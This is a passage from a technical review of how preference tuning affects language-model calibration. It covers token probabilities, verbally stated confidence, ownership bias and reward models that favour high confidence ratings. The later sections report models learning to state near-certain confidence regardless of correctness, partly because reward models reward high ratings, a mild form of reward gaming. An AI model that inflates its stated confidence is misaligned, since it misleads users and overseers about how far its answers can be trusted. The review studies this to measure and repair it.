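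DACA still fits only one number, so it would "repair" the model that always gives 95% just as well as fitting with labels would. It also works with an unrelated base model as the reference. On MedMCQA, a set of medical exam questions, Luo and colleagues used it to reduce GPT-4o's ECE from 0.212 to between 0.070 and 0.080, whether the reference was Gemma 3 12B, Qwen2.5 7B or Llama 3 8B. These models mainly supply an estimate of how hard the questions are, and provide no information about GPT-4o's own uncertainty before tuning.

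Comparing training stages is more informative. Luo and colleagues applied DACA on MedMCQA to Llama 3.1 8B after instruction tuning, after DPO, and after further reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The Brier scores were 0.237, 0.282 and 0.282 before scaling, and 0.213, 0.212 and 0.212 after it. A single temperature per model removed all the harm that DPO had done to the Brier score. Unless accuracy changed a good deal between the stages, DPO and the later reinforcement learning left the model's confidence about as informative as it had been after instruction tuning. The comparison doesn't include a base model, so it doesn't show what instruction tuning did.

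DACA also helps to explain the failures on TruthfulQA. For Qwen2.5 32B Instruct, it reduced the ECE of P(True) on that dataset from 0.310 to 0.052. Luo and colleagues read P(True) from the model's probabilities, without sampling, so the scores kept small differences near 100% that temperature scaling could widen.

### Mapping the tuned model's state back to the base model

Tan and colleagues' method, BaseCal, uses the base model to estimate confidence separately for each question. In its simpler version, the tuned model answers the question, and the base model then takes the question and that answer as input. The confidence is the average probability that the base model gives to the answer's tokens.

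The other version avoids running the base model on each new answer. Tan and colleagues recorded the final hidden states of both models on the same text, for up to 10,000 questions per dataset, and fitted a linear map from the tuned state $h_{\text{tuned}}$ to the base state:

$$\min_{W,\,b}\; \big\| W h_{\text{tuned}} + b - h_{\text{base}} \big\|^2 .$$

For a new answer, the method applies the map to the tuned model's states, passes the result through the base model's output layer, and averages the probabilities of the answer's tokens. No step uses correct answers. On TriviaQA, this reduced the ECE of Olmo2 7B Instruct from 0.212 to 0.031, close to the 0.027 from running the base model itself. The method worked at least as well after DPO and reinforcement learning as after instruction tuning alone, where ECE fell from 0.163 to 0.058.

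Tan and colleagues conclude that tuning doesn't entirely remove the information needed for calibration. Their Brier scores help examine this more closely, because each row of the table compares methods on the same answers from the same tuned model. DACA applies only to multiple-choice questions here.

| Tuned model and dataset | Unscaled | One $T$ from labels | One $T$ from DACA | Base model | Linear map |
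|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, TriviaQA | 0.209 | 0.170 | – | 0.172 | 0.185 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, TriviaQA | 0.312 | 0.185 | – | 0.179 | 0.192 |
| Olmo2 7B, TriviaQA | 0.247 | 0.194 | – | 0.195 | 0.197 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU | 0.215 | 0.202 | 0.180 | 0.147 | 0.150 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, MMLU | 0.261 | 0.235 | 0.162 | 0.147 | 0.166 |
| Olmo2 7B, MMLU | 0.276 | 0.228 | 0.190 | 0.172 | 0.177 |

On TriviaQA, rescaling with a single temperature made the tuned models' probabilities about as good as the base models' probabilities for the same answers. For Llama and Olmo2, the tuned and base probabilities both had an ECE of about 0.03 or less, so they must also have separated right answers from wrong ones about equally well. This is good evidence for the reporting explanation, at least for short factual answers.

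On MMLU the tuned models' probabilities did worse than the base models' under either temperature. DACA did much better than the labelled fit for Qwen2.5, so the labelled fit had missed a better temperature, but DACA still trailed the base model in all three cases. Tuning may have removed some information from the probabilities of the answer letters. However, the comparison favours the base model, because its probabilities add separate evidence about the tuned model's answer. If the base model would have chosen a different letter, its low probability for the tuned model's choice is a sign of possible error that the tuned model's own probabilities couldn't have provided, even if tuning had removed no information.

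The linear map doesn't have this advantage, because its only input for a new answer is the tuned model's state. For Llama on MMLU, the map scored 0.150, nearly matching the base model and doing much better than either temperature. The tuned model's final state therefore contained information about its reliability that was missing from the probability of its chosen letter. Olmo2 shows the same pattern, while for Qwen2.5 the map did about as well as DACA. In principle, a suitable calculation on the logits of the whole vocabulary could also recover this information, because the output layer normally turns different states into different sets of logits.

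The map for an 8-billion-parameter Llama has nearly 17 million weights, whereas a temperature is a single number. The map might therefore have learned to recognise questions that any model finds hard, a worry that also applies to probes trained on correctness. Its average ECE was practically the same on question-answering datasets it hadn't seen in training, so it didn't merely memorise one dataset. But even an accurate map reproduces the base model's miscalibration. For Llama on SQuAD questions without their passages, ECE was 0.313 with the map, 0.296 with the base model itself and 0.091 with a temperature fitted to labelled answers.

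## Confidence stated in words and numbers

Anyone can ask a chatbot how sure it is, without access to its probabilities. In 2023 this looked like a way around the damage that preference tuning does to calibration, because the confidence that tuned models stated in numbers was often better calibrated than their answer probabilities. Later measurements are less encouraging and suggest that problems with stated confidence begin before preference tuning.

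### The 2023 finding

Tian and colleagues tested gpt-3.5-turbo (the model behind ChatGPT at the time), GPT-4, Claude 1, Claude 2 and Llama 2 70B Chat. They used 1,000 questions each from TriviaQA and SciQ, and all 817 from TruthfulQA. The models wrote short answers without being given options. The simplest prompt asked for a best guess and the probability, from 0.0 to 1.0, that it was correct. Other prompts asked for two or four guesses with a probability for each, and the guess with the highest probability counted as the answer. For comparison, they also measured confidence by the agreement among ten sampled answers.

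Each cell in the table gives the unscaled ECE for the ten samples, for confidence stated with one guess, and for confidence stated with four guesses, in that order.

| Model | TriviaQA | SciQ | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-3.5-turbo | 0.140 / 0.068 / 0.054 | 0.256 / 0.234 / 0.065 | 0.451 / 0.389 / 0.203 |
| GPT-4 | 0.078 / 0.024 / 0.041 | 0.219 / 0.201 / 0.056 | 0.445 / 0.350 / 0.198 |
| Claude 1 | 0.074 / 0.049 / 0.075 | 0.216 / 0.265 / 0.151 | 0.432 / 0.440 / 0.372 |
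| Claude 2 | 0.089 / 0.072 / 0.072 | 0.181 / 0.204 / 0.048 | 0.409 / 0.345 / 0.274 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 0.151 / 0.071 / 0.069 | 0.266 / 0.196 / 0.105 | 0.405 / 0.386 / 0.231 |

On TriviaQA, asking for confidence as a number halved the ECE of gpt-3.5-turbo and cut GPT-4's by more than two thirds. With a single guess, the gains on SciQ were small, and both Claude models' stated confidence was less well calibrated there than confidence estimated from their own samples. Asking for four guesses helped much more on the two harder datasets. Tian and colleagues compare this with the finding from psychology that people become less overconfident when they have to consider alternatives.

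The extra guesses probably helped by lowering the stated confidence rather than by making it more informative. Tian and colleagues measure how well confidence ranks answers by sorting the answers by confidence, computing the accuracy of the most confident 10%, 20% and so on, and taking the area under that curve. Asking gpt-3.5-turbo for four guesses instead of one barely changed this area on SciQ (0.744 to 0.763) and reduced it on TruthfulQA (0.545 to 0.455).

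By the same measure, the stated-confidence results for Claude 1 and Llama 2 are weaker than their ECE suggests. On TriviaQA, Claude 1 scored 0.915 with samples and 0.839 with stated confidence, and Llama 2 scored 0.865 and 0.793. Stated confidence was closer to the models' average accuracy but less useful for finding errors. Some of the gap may come from higher accuracy with samples, which also raises the score, since the most common of ten answers is probably right more often than a single guess.

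Small changes in the prompt also affected calibration. When gpt-3.5-turbo gave its answer first and its probability in a second turn, ECE on SciQ was 0.340, worse than the 0.256 obtained from samples. Reasoning step by step before answering didn't improve calibration either.

These results all compare two measures of confidence from the same tuned models. Tian and colleagues didn't ask a base model to state its confidence as a number, so their results don't show how tuning affected stated confidence.

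### High numbers, whatever the question

In *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*, Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2023) found much worse calibration on a wider range of tasks, including arithmetic, law and business ethics. Most of the confidence values the five models stated were between 80% and 100%, usually in multiples of five. Averaged over eight datasets, ECE ranged from 0.18 for GPT-4 to 0.52 for GPT-3, and AUROC ranged from 0.63 for GPT-4 to 0.51 (practically chance) for GPT-3.

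Like polarised token probabilities, near-constant stated confidence can look well calibrated when a model gets most answers right. On GSM8K, GPT-3.5 had an ECE of 0.66 when it had to answer immediately and 0.10 when it could reason first. ECE fell because accuracy rose towards the stated confidence. Stated confidence became no better at separating right answers from wrong ones, and its AUROC fell from 0.65 to 0.55. After reasoning, GPT-4 stated 100% confidence in every GSM8K answer and was right 93.6% of the time, which gives a low ECE of 0.064 but an AUROC of 0.5, the same as chance.

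Agreement between samples did much better on these tasks. With five reasoned answers per question, GPT-3.5's AUROC on GSM8K was 0.93, and its average ECE over five datasets was 0.19, against 0.25 for the confidence it stated after a single chain of reasoning. Tian and colleagues found the reverse, and the reasoning probably explains the difference. A tuned model tends to give the same short answer when asked a trivia question ten times, but separate attempts at a hard calculation often produce different answers.

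Small open models show the clustering in an extreme form. Cacioli (2026), in *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3-9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, put 524 TriviaQA questions to seven instruction-tuned models with 3 to 9 billion parameters and asked for a confidence from 0 to 100 with each answer. On average, the models stated a confidence of at least 95% in 91.7% of the usable replies. Two models, Llama 3 8B Instruct and Gemma 2 9B, never stated one below 50%. AUROC ranged from 0.53 to 0.68.

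Cacioli also tried a scale of ten phrases, from "No chance" to "Almost certain", but five models' accuracy fell below 5% with that prompt. The prompt asked them to classify their confidence in "the answer above" without asking for an answer, so it is a poor test of whether words work better than numbers.

Cacioli's argument that no rescaling can recover distinctions the model never wrote down holds when the stated confidence is constant, but values near the ceiling still vary slightly. In Cacioli's *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), an unmodified Gemma 3 4B stated 95% or more for 97.7% of its TriviaQA answers, of which 57% were right. If those high values had all been the same, AUROC could not have exceeded 0.53, even with every lower value on a wrong answer. The measured AUROC was 0.554, so the differences between "95%" and "100%" must have carried a little information.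 The model's own probabilities carried far more. The entropy of the first answer token, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many tokens, had an AUROC of 0.701 on the same questions. The reporting explanation predicts this gap for a model whose information doesn't reach the number it writes.

Small models may express confidence especially badly in numbers. In *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence*, Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi (2026) gave Qwen3 4B short stories, such as one in which a pencil is in a red, white or blue box and the text rules out only the white one. If asked whether the pencil is in the blue box, the model should answer that it might be. It wrongly expressed certainty in 14% of 300 such cases. When the prompt invited it to answer "I don't know", it gave a definite answer in 27%, and when it had to rate its confidence from 1 to 5, it gave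 a 5 in 80%. The three prompts differ in more than format, so the comparison is rough. Tian and colleagues found that in larger models from 2023, numbers were about as well calibrated as phrases, or better.

### Asking about wrong answers too

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues seem to reach the opposite conclusion to Tian and colleagues. They used the six pairs of base and tuned models whose letter probabilities they had compared on MMLU. For each question, they presented each of the four options in turn as the answer and asked the model how confident it was that the answer was correct. The model replied with a percentage or one of seven phrases from "very low" to "very high". They measured P(True) in the same way. The table gives ECE averaged over the six models. In its last two rows, the tuned models use the chat template.

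| Model and framing | P(True) | Percentage | Phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.096 | 0.393 | 0.340 |
| Tuned, answer in the model's turn | 0.288 | 0.608 | 0.501 |
| Tuned, answer in the user's turn | 0.190 | 0.429 | 0.240 |

When the answer was in the model's own turn, stated percentages and confidence phrases were both worse calibrated after tuning in all six models. The same was true without the chat template, so the template alone can't be the cause.

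Most of the conflict with the 2023 results comes from the questions the two groups asked. A model that answers 90% of trivia questions correctly and always states 90% confidence would be perfectly calibrated if scored only on the answers it chose, as in Tian and colleagues' experiments. The same model would have an ECE of 0.65 if asked about all four options of a multiple-choice question, as in the other study, because it would state 90% confidence in each option when only one in four is right.

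Tuned Gemma 3 4B behaves almost exactly like a model that states 96.3% confidence in every option, right or wrong. It had an ECE of 0.713 for percentages and a Brier score of 0.695, while that hypothetical model would have the same ECE and a Brier score of 0.696.

The two studies also use different baselines. Tian and colleagues compared a tuned model's stated confidence with its own samples, while Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues compared it with the base model's stated confidence. Their findings are compatible, because a tuned model's percentage can be a better guide than ten near-identical samples and still be worse than the one the base model would have given.

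Rating all four options is the harder test and in some ways the better one, because a model that can tell right from wrong should give low confidence to Majuro as the capital of Palau, whoever proposes it. But people rarely ask a chatbot to rate an answer it would never have given, so these ECE values are weak evidence of how far to trust the confidence a model states in an ordinary reply.

### Overconfidence in one's own answers

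The last two rows of the table differ in where the answer appears. In one version, the conversation shows the answer as the model's earlier reply, and the user asks how confident it is in "your answer". In the other, the user's message contains both the question and the answer and asks about "the answer". Percentages were 18 points higher on average when the answer appeared as the model's own, and phrases, converted to numbers, were 27 points higher. Only one of the four options can be correct, so the model's confidences in them should add up to 100%. Depending on how the model gave its confidence, the average total ranged from 135% to 243% when the answer appeared in the user's message, and from 198% to 315% when it appeared as the model's own.

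Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues call this ownership bias and suggest that a model treats having given an answer as evidence that the answer is correct. Sycophancy, the tendency of tuned models to agree with their users, would instead have raised confidence in the user's answers.

In an ordinary conversation that would be a sensible inference. Qwen3 30B gets 83% of these questions right, so an answer it chose itself is much more likely to be correct than a randomly picked option. In this experiment, however, the researchers wrote all four options into the model's turn, including the three wrong ones, so the inference would mislead the model. This can't fully explain the effect, which also appeared in tests with one open-ended answer per question. On GSM8K, TruthfulQA and a version of MMLU without options, presenting the answer as the model's own raised average ECE by between 0.06 and 0.18. GPT-5.2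 also showed the effect on MMLU, giving percentages 11 points higher for its own answers.

An earlier result fits this pattern. Xiong and colleagues tried several prompts on GPT-4 and got the most consistent improvement by asking about the answer in a separate chat, where nothing marked it as the model's own.

The change of framing also gives evidence about what models retain after tuning. When confidence was stated in phrases, the change lowered the Brier score from 0.476 to 0.060 for Qwen3 4B and from 0.492 to 0.064 for Qwen3 30B. Their base models had scored 0.360 and 0.281. The tuned models could evidently tell right options from wrong ones very well, but almost none of this ability showed under the original framing. The result needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it, because scores this low are surprising for models that get between a sixth and a quarter of such questions wrong,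 and the other four models improved much less.

### Reasoning before giving a number

Reasoning models state their confidence more accurately than ordinary chat models. In *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025) compared six reasoning models with instruction-tuned counterparts of the same size (32 billion parameters) on six sets of questions. After reasoning, each model chose one of ten confidence ranges. Yoon and colleagues report that the reasoning models were better calibrated on every measure in 33 of the 36 comparisons. That count is less reliable than it seems, because the published figures for two of the reasoning models, QwQ and Qwen3 in thinking mode, are identical to the last digit, so one set must be a copying error.

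Reasoning models still gave better confidence estimates in the remaining comparisons, and higher accuracy can't explain the difference. On TriviaQA, a version of Qwen2.5 32B trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning had an ECE of 0.042, against 0.129 for Qwen2.5 32B Instruct, with almost the same accuracy. On NonambigQA, another set of factual questions, GLM-Z1 was less accurate than GLM-4 (57% against 64%) but had a higher AUROC (0.721 against 0.643).

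Yoon and colleagues tested which part of the reasoning helps by editing the DeepSeek-trained model's reasoning on TriviaQA and having the model state its answer and confidence again.

| Reasoning the model could see | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| All of it | 0.042 | 0.782 |
| Without the closing assessment of its confidence | 0.063 | 0.763 |
| Without phrases such as "I think" and "maybe" | 0.109 | 0.837 |
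| Without alternatives and second thoughts | 0.161 | 0.734 |
| None | 0.150 | 0.689 |

Explicit reflection on confidence made little difference. Whether the model had considered other answers mattered more. Without the phrases of doubt, the model almost always stated its confidence as 95% or 65%, which made it more overconfident but better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

Ordinary chat models also improved when the prompt contained three examples of this style of reasoning. GLM-4's ECE on TriviaQA fell from 0.150 to 0.029, and its AUROC rose from 0.631 to 0.796. The examples did not change the model's weights, so tuning had not made GLM-4 unable to state its confidence well. It is less clear that the prompt uncovered information the model already had, because working through several candidate answers is close to sampling several times and may produce new evidence about the model's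 reliability.

Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, found a similar contrast on a task whose true probabilities come from American life tables. Each model receives a person's sex and minimum age, guesses the age at death, and states the probability that the guess will be within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. The average ECE was 0.037 for five reasoning models and 0.150 for six chat models.

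The chat models' confidence barely responded to difficulty, which was their main failing. Michael and colleagues measure this as a slope, the rate at which overconfidence grows as the best achievable probability falls. A model that always stated the same number would have a slope of about 1. Claude Haiku 3 had a slope of 0.996, the chat models averaged 0.73 and the reasoning models 0.17. However, a model could do well on this task by calculating from mortality statistics, without any ability to estimate its own reliability.

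### Frontier models

On the six question sets in that study, including the life-expectancy task, the eleven models stated 88% confidence on average and were right 79% of the time. They were overconfident on hard sets, such as law-school logic puzzles, and underconfident on easy ones. People show the same pattern. Any forecaster whose confidence is only loosely related to difficulty would show it too, so Michael and colleagues see no need for a special explanation of overconfidence on hard questions.

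The best recent models do better than this average, but recent models vary widely. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested fifteen models on 200 unpublished four-option questions. Some were calculations or spatial puzzles, some asked for a particular word in a well-known book, and some concerned facts that a model could hardly know, such as the colour of a kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. Guessing at random and stating 25% confidence would give a Brier score of 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 0.103, while five models scored worse than the random guesser. The worst score was 0.367, from Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which is also a recent model.

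Gemini 3.1 Pro was right on 82.7% of the questions, and a constant confidence of 82.7% would have scored 0.143. Its stated confidence must therefore have separated some right answers from wrong ones. A model could achieve much of this separation just by recognising the unknowable questions as a group, which is easier than spotting its own mistakes in arithmetic. Claude Opus 4.6 was mildly underconfident on all four kinds of question, which is rare in this literature.

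Overconfidence returns on harder tasks. In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026), the three best-calibrated models at filling gaps in proofs, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 and Claude Opus 4.5, had calibration errors of 0.12 to 0.13. At the highest confidence level, GPT-5.2's error was only 0.008, but Gemini's was still 0.12. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) tested models that search for evidence before they answer. On questions with buried evidence, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol stated at least 90% confidence in 118 of 123 answers. Its confidence in those answers averaged 98%, but only 81% of them were right. Of the five answers with lower confidence, one was right. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 stated a wider range of confidence levels. It was close to calibrated when the evidence was easy to find and mildly overconfident when it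 was not.

Han, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *How Calibrated Are OpenAI’s o3 and o4-mini?*, report that these two reasoning models had significantly lower calibration errors than their predecessors on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions from many academic fields.

Developers' system cards, the reports that accompany a model's release, also describe confidence expressed without numbers. In its card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic notes "a surprising number of cases" in which the model confidently stated an answer it was unsure about. If that diagnosis is right, the model's replies failed to express its internal uncertainty.

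A model can also express doubt by declining to answer, which amounts to a confidence scale with two levels. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* uses figures from the GPT-5 system card to compare two models on SimpleQA. The older o4-mini declined 1% of the questions, answered 24% correctly and got 75% wrong. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini declined 52%, answered 22% correctly and got 26% wrong. If o4-mini had declined half the questions at random, it would have answered only about 12% correctly. If the two models know roughly the same facts, the newer one mostly declined questions it would have got wrong.

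A model's willingness to answer can also change between versions. According to Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5.1 declines factual questions less often than Mythos 5, so it gives more right answers and more wrong ones, and its net score is slightly lower. This looks more like a change in the threshold for answering than in the model's ability to assess its own reliability.

### Base models state confidence badly too

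The base models in Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues' comparison were already poor at stating confidence. Their percentages had an average ECE of 0.393, but their probabilities for the answer letters had an ECE of 0.04 to 0.10. A model that rated every option at 25% would have an ECE of zero and a Brier score of 0.1875. Five of the six base models had a worse Brier score than that with percentages, and all six did with phrases. Their P(True) scores for the same options averaged 0.163. The gap between a model's probabilities and its stated confidence therefore exists before any post-training.

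Pretraining gives little reason to expect a model's stated percentages to be accurate. The log loss trains a base model to match its probabilities to the text that people write, so it could learn to state accurate percentages only if the percentages in that text tracked the truth. Suppose that writers who attach a percentage to an answer choose "95%" in 40% of cases, whether or not they are right. When the question is the capital of Palau, the base model then does best to give "95" a probability of 40% after both the correct answer, "Ngerulmud", and the wrong answer, "Koror". Its predictions of the next word are perfectly calibrated, but the percentage it writes doesn't indicate whether the answer is right. Xiong and colleagues similarly suspect that the round, high numbers imitate the way people talk about confidence.

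The evidence on base models is limited, however. When Cacioli checked Llama 3 8B's base model before the main experiment, it stated no confidence because it just continued the text. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues got around this by comparing each possible percentage's log probability after the question with its log probability in a neutral prompt without the question, and choosing the percentage with the largest increase. The subtraction was meant to avoid favouring short or common numbers. If "95%" has a probability of 0.40 in the neutral prompt and 0.36 with the question, while "60%" rises from 0.01 to 0.02, their method records 60%, although the model would write 95% far more often. They used the same method for base and tuned models, so it doesn't favour either group in any obvious way, but the results are not quite what a user would see. The base models also had no solved examples to follow,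 and such examples had greatly improved the calibration of base models' answer letters in He and colleagues' tests.

Despite these reservations, preference tuning cannot be the only cause of bad stated confidence, since models without preference tuning also state their confidence badly. We also can't conclude from a tuned model's uninformative "95%" that tuning removed information, because a base model can write equally poor numbers while its token probabilities are well calibrated.

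Post-training still worsened calibration, raising the average ECE of stated percentages from 0.393 to 0.608. This comparison covers all of post-training, so it can't separate the effect of instruction tuning from that of reinforcement learning. The reinforcement learning used PPO, the usual algorithm for RLHF, with a reward model that may give higher scores to confident answers.

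## Reward models that prefer confident answers

*Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared models just before and just after preference tuning to isolate its effect on stated confidence. Stated confidence rose after tuning, which the paper attributes to the reward model.

One study compared two open models before and after preference tuning: an instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B, tuned with PPO, and Tulu 2 7B, tuned with DPO. Each version answered multiple-choice questions from CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, and rated its confidence from 0 to 10. The ratings were spread fairly widely before preference tuning but were mostly near the top of the scale afterward. The same shift appeared on five other datasets. Higher ratings alone don't prove overconfidence, because preference tuning may also have made the answers more accurate.

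### The same response with a different number

Leng and colleagues used RewardBench to test whether reward models favour high confidence ratings. The benchmark has nearly 3,000 prompts, each with a better response ("chosen") and a worse one ("rejected"). They added an instruction to each prompt asking for a confidence rating, and ended the responses with a line such as "Confidence: 9". The ratings were chosen at random, from 7 to 10 for high confidence and from 0 to 3 for low confidence.

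The table shows how often each side won in the four conditions. ArmoRM is an open reward model, and the second column is the reward model that Leng and colleagues later used to train Llama 3. Tulu 2 DPO is a language model, but a DPO model can also score responses because DPO training uses $\beta \log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ as the reward. The percentages exclude the few pairs with no recorded preference.

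| Comparison | ArmoRM | Llama 3 reward model | Tulu 2 DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ratings: chosen beats rejected | 92% | 83% | 75% |
| Chosen with low rating beats rejected with high rating | 41% | 48% | 64% |
| Same chosen response: high rating beats low | 97% | 97% | 60% |
| Same rejected response: high rating beats low | 87% | 94% | 59% |

The last row is the main evidence of bias. A reward model should favour the high rating on a good response, but the one tested here also favoured it on most of the bad ones. In the second row, the ratings made ArmoRM prefer the worse response in most pairs.

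However, a rejected response isn't necessarily wrong. In one example from Leng and colleagues, the user asks how to detail a car, and the rejected response sensibly describes washing, polishing and vacuuming it. The preferred response may just have been more thorough. A reward model that scores "Confidence: 9" above "Confidence: 2" after such an answer isn't obviously wrong.

The test is also artificial. Preference datasets rarely contain confidence ratings, so the reward models had little training on such text and may have treated "Confidence: 2" as a poor grade for the response. The preference for high ratings is widespread, but its strength depends heavily on the model and the prompt. All fifteen models that Leng and colleagues tested favoured high ratings on rejected responses when the prompt included an instruction asking for a rating, and thirteen did without it. Without the instruction,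 ArmoRM favoured the high rating on only 53% of rejected responses, while the Llama 3 reward model still did so on 87%.

### From the reward model to the language model

During PPO, an additional network called the critic predicts the score the reward model will give each response. PPO makes the tokens of a response more likely if the actual score is higher than predicted, and less likely if it is lower.

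Suppose a training prompt asks for the capital of Palau and a confidence rating. The model sometimes replies "Koror. Confidence: 9" and sometimes "Koror. Confidence: 2". Koror is wrong in both cases, but the reward model gives the first reply a score of 1.2 and the second a score of 1.0. If the critic predicts 1.1, PPO reinforces the first reply and discourages the second. The two effects on "Koror" largely cancel, while "9" becomes more likely after it and "2" less likely.

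At the optimum of RLHF with $\beta = 0.1$, a reward gap of 0.2 in favor of "9" multiplies the odds of the model writing "9" rather than "2" by $e^{2}$, or about 7.4. Suppose the model uses only these two ratings and, before PPO, writes "9" after 70% of its right answers and 40% of its wrong ones. At the optimum, it writes "9" after 95% of its right answers and 83% of its wrong ones.

AUROC also falls in this example, from 0.65 to 0.56, even though the reward for a "9" was the same for right and wrong answers. It falls because most ratings now tie at the top of the scale, whereas adding one point to every rating would have left it unchanged. The model's probability of writing "9" still differs between right and wrong answers, but that probability can't be observed from a single rating per answer. A lower AUROC for stated confidence after PPO is therefore compatible with the reporting explanation.

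All this assumes that the training prompts ask for a confidence rating. Ordinary prompts don't, so training on them with PPO can raise the ratings only indirectly. For example, PPO might discourage phrases such as "I'm not sure", and the model might generalise from this to giving higher ratings when asked for them.

### Two repairs

Leng and colleagues propose two ways to remove the bias, neither of which needs an answer key. PPO-M changes the reward model. It starts with a trained reward model $R$ and fine-tunes it on pairs of chosen and rejected responses, $y_c$ and $y_r$, with random high ratings $h$ and low ratings $l$ attached. The loss is

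$$-\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(R(x, y_c, h_c) - R(x, y_c, l_c)\big) + \log \sigma\big(R(x, y_r, l_r) - R(x, y_r, h_r)\big)\Big],$$

where the prompt $x$ includes the request for a rating. The first term trains the reward model to prefer a high rating on the chosen response, and the second a low rating on the rejected one. After this fine-tuning, the Llama 3 reward model favoured the high rating on 38% of rejected responses instead of 94%. Its accuracy on pairs without ratings hardly changed.

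Leng and colleagues wanted fewer pairs in which the rejected response was correct, so where their source data included quality scores, they kept only pairs with a large gap between the scores. In one set of mathematics problems, for instance, two responses with similar scores often reached the same answer.

PPO-C leaves the reward model alone and adjusts its score. If a response includes a rating, PPO-C removes it before scoring the response, which gives $\hat r$. The final reward is

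$$r = \hat r + w\,(\hat r - \Delta)\,(s - 0.5),$$

where $s$ is the rating rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and $w$ is 2 in the main experiments. $\Delta$ is a running average of past rewards, which moves a tenth of the way towards the average of each new batch:

$$\Delta_t = 0.1\,\bar r_t + 0.9\,\Delta_{t-1}.$$

Suppose the running average is 1.0 and "Koror" without a rating scores 0.4. With "Confidence: 9", the reward is $0.4 + 2 \times (-0.6) \times 0.4 = -0.08$. With "Confidence: 2", it is $0.4 + 2 \times (-0.6) \times (-0.3) = 0.76$. The wrong answer now gets a higher reward when its stated confidence is low. If "Ngerulmud" scores 1.6, the rewards are 2.08 with a 9 and 1.24 with a 2, so a good answer gets a higher reward when its stated confidence is high.

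This adjustment is linear in $s$, so a rating of 10 or 0 always maximises the reward, and a fully optimised model would never state 7. A reward of one point per right answer had the same defect for token probabilities. The comparison with a running average is also questionable because, as Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) note in *Reward Bias Substitution*, preference data determine rewards only up to a constant that can differ from prompt to prompt. If a reward model gives high scores to every answer about Palau, "Koror" may exceed the average too, and PPO-C will then encourage high confidence in it.

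### What the training runs show

Leng and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B with ordinary PPO and with each of the two repairs. They also ran a version that kept ordinary PPO's reward model and 20,480 prompts but added an instruction to rate confidence to a quarter of the single-turn prompts. The table gives ECE, AUROC and accuracy, in that order, for Llama 3. The model answered the SciQ and CommonsenseQA questions directly and the GSM8K problems after reasoning.

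| Version of Llama 3 8B | SciQ | CommonsenseQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction-tuned (SFT) | 0.093 / 0.607 / 87% | 0.208 / 0.589 / 72% | 0.437 / 0.514 / 55% |
| Ordinary PPO | 0.068 / 0.651 / 91% | 0.173 / 0.582 / 76% | 0.257 / 0.523 / 74% |
| PPO with confidence prompts | 0.096 / 0.505 / 90% | 0.222 / 0.511 / 77% | 0.255 / 0.504 / 74% |
| PPO-M | 0.027 / 0.612 / 90% | 0.121 / 0.557 / 77% | 0.191 / 0.550 / 77% |
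| PPO-C | 0.032 / 0.589 / 91% | 0.046 / 0.584 / 77% | 0.155 / 0.558 / 76% |

The results of Leng and colleagues don't support their claim that ordinary PPO raises ECE and lowers AUROC. Two models, two ways of answering and six datasets give 24 comparisons between the instruction-tuned model and ordinary PPO. With PPO, ECE fell in 13 of them, and AUROC fell in 15, not many more than half.

However, ordinary PPO seemed to raise stated confidence. When a model is overconfident at every confidence level, ECE equals average confidence minus accuracy, so average confidence equals ECE plus accuracy. These models were overconfident at nearly every level, so this sum is a good approximation of their average confidence. The sum rose in all 24 comparisons, by about one percentage point on average. ECE often fell because accuracy rose by more.

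The effect was much larger for Llama 3 when the prompts asked for a rating. By the same approximation, its average confidence over the twelve tests was 94% after instruction tuning, 95% after ordinary PPO and 99% after PPO with confidence prompts. In three tests, ECE and accuracy add up to exactly 100% and AUROC is exactly 0.5, so the model must have rated its confidence 10 out of 10 every time. One of these was GSM8K without reasoning, where 10% of its answers were right.

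Mistral's average confidence rose only from 96% to 97%. In its training, the penalty for drifting from the reference model was initially five times as strong and the learning rate was one fifth as high, so PPO may have had less opportunity to exploit the bias. The reward model was also different.

The clearest causal evidence comes from comparing PPO-M to PPO with confidence prompts, since the two differ only in the reward model. Replacing the ordinary reward model with the repaired one lowered ECE in all 24 comparisons. So when training prompts ask for confidence ratings, how the reward model scores them affects the confidence the language model states. This doesn't explain the overconfidence of chat models whose training prompts never asked for a rating. Ordinary PPO, which is closer to how those models were trained, had only a small effect.

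PPO-M and PPO-C were better at lowering stated confidence than at making it distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones. Compared with ordinary PPO, PPO-M reduced ECE in 23 of 24 comparisons and PPO-C in all 24, but AUROC rose in only 13 with PPO-M and 16 with PPO-C. On CommonsenseQA, PPO-C cut ECE from 0.173 to 0.046 while AUROC stayed at 0.58. General ability suffered little. On MT-Bench, a test of conversation, Llama 3 scored 8.00 after ordinary PPO, 8.05 after PPO-M and 7.87 after PPO-C.

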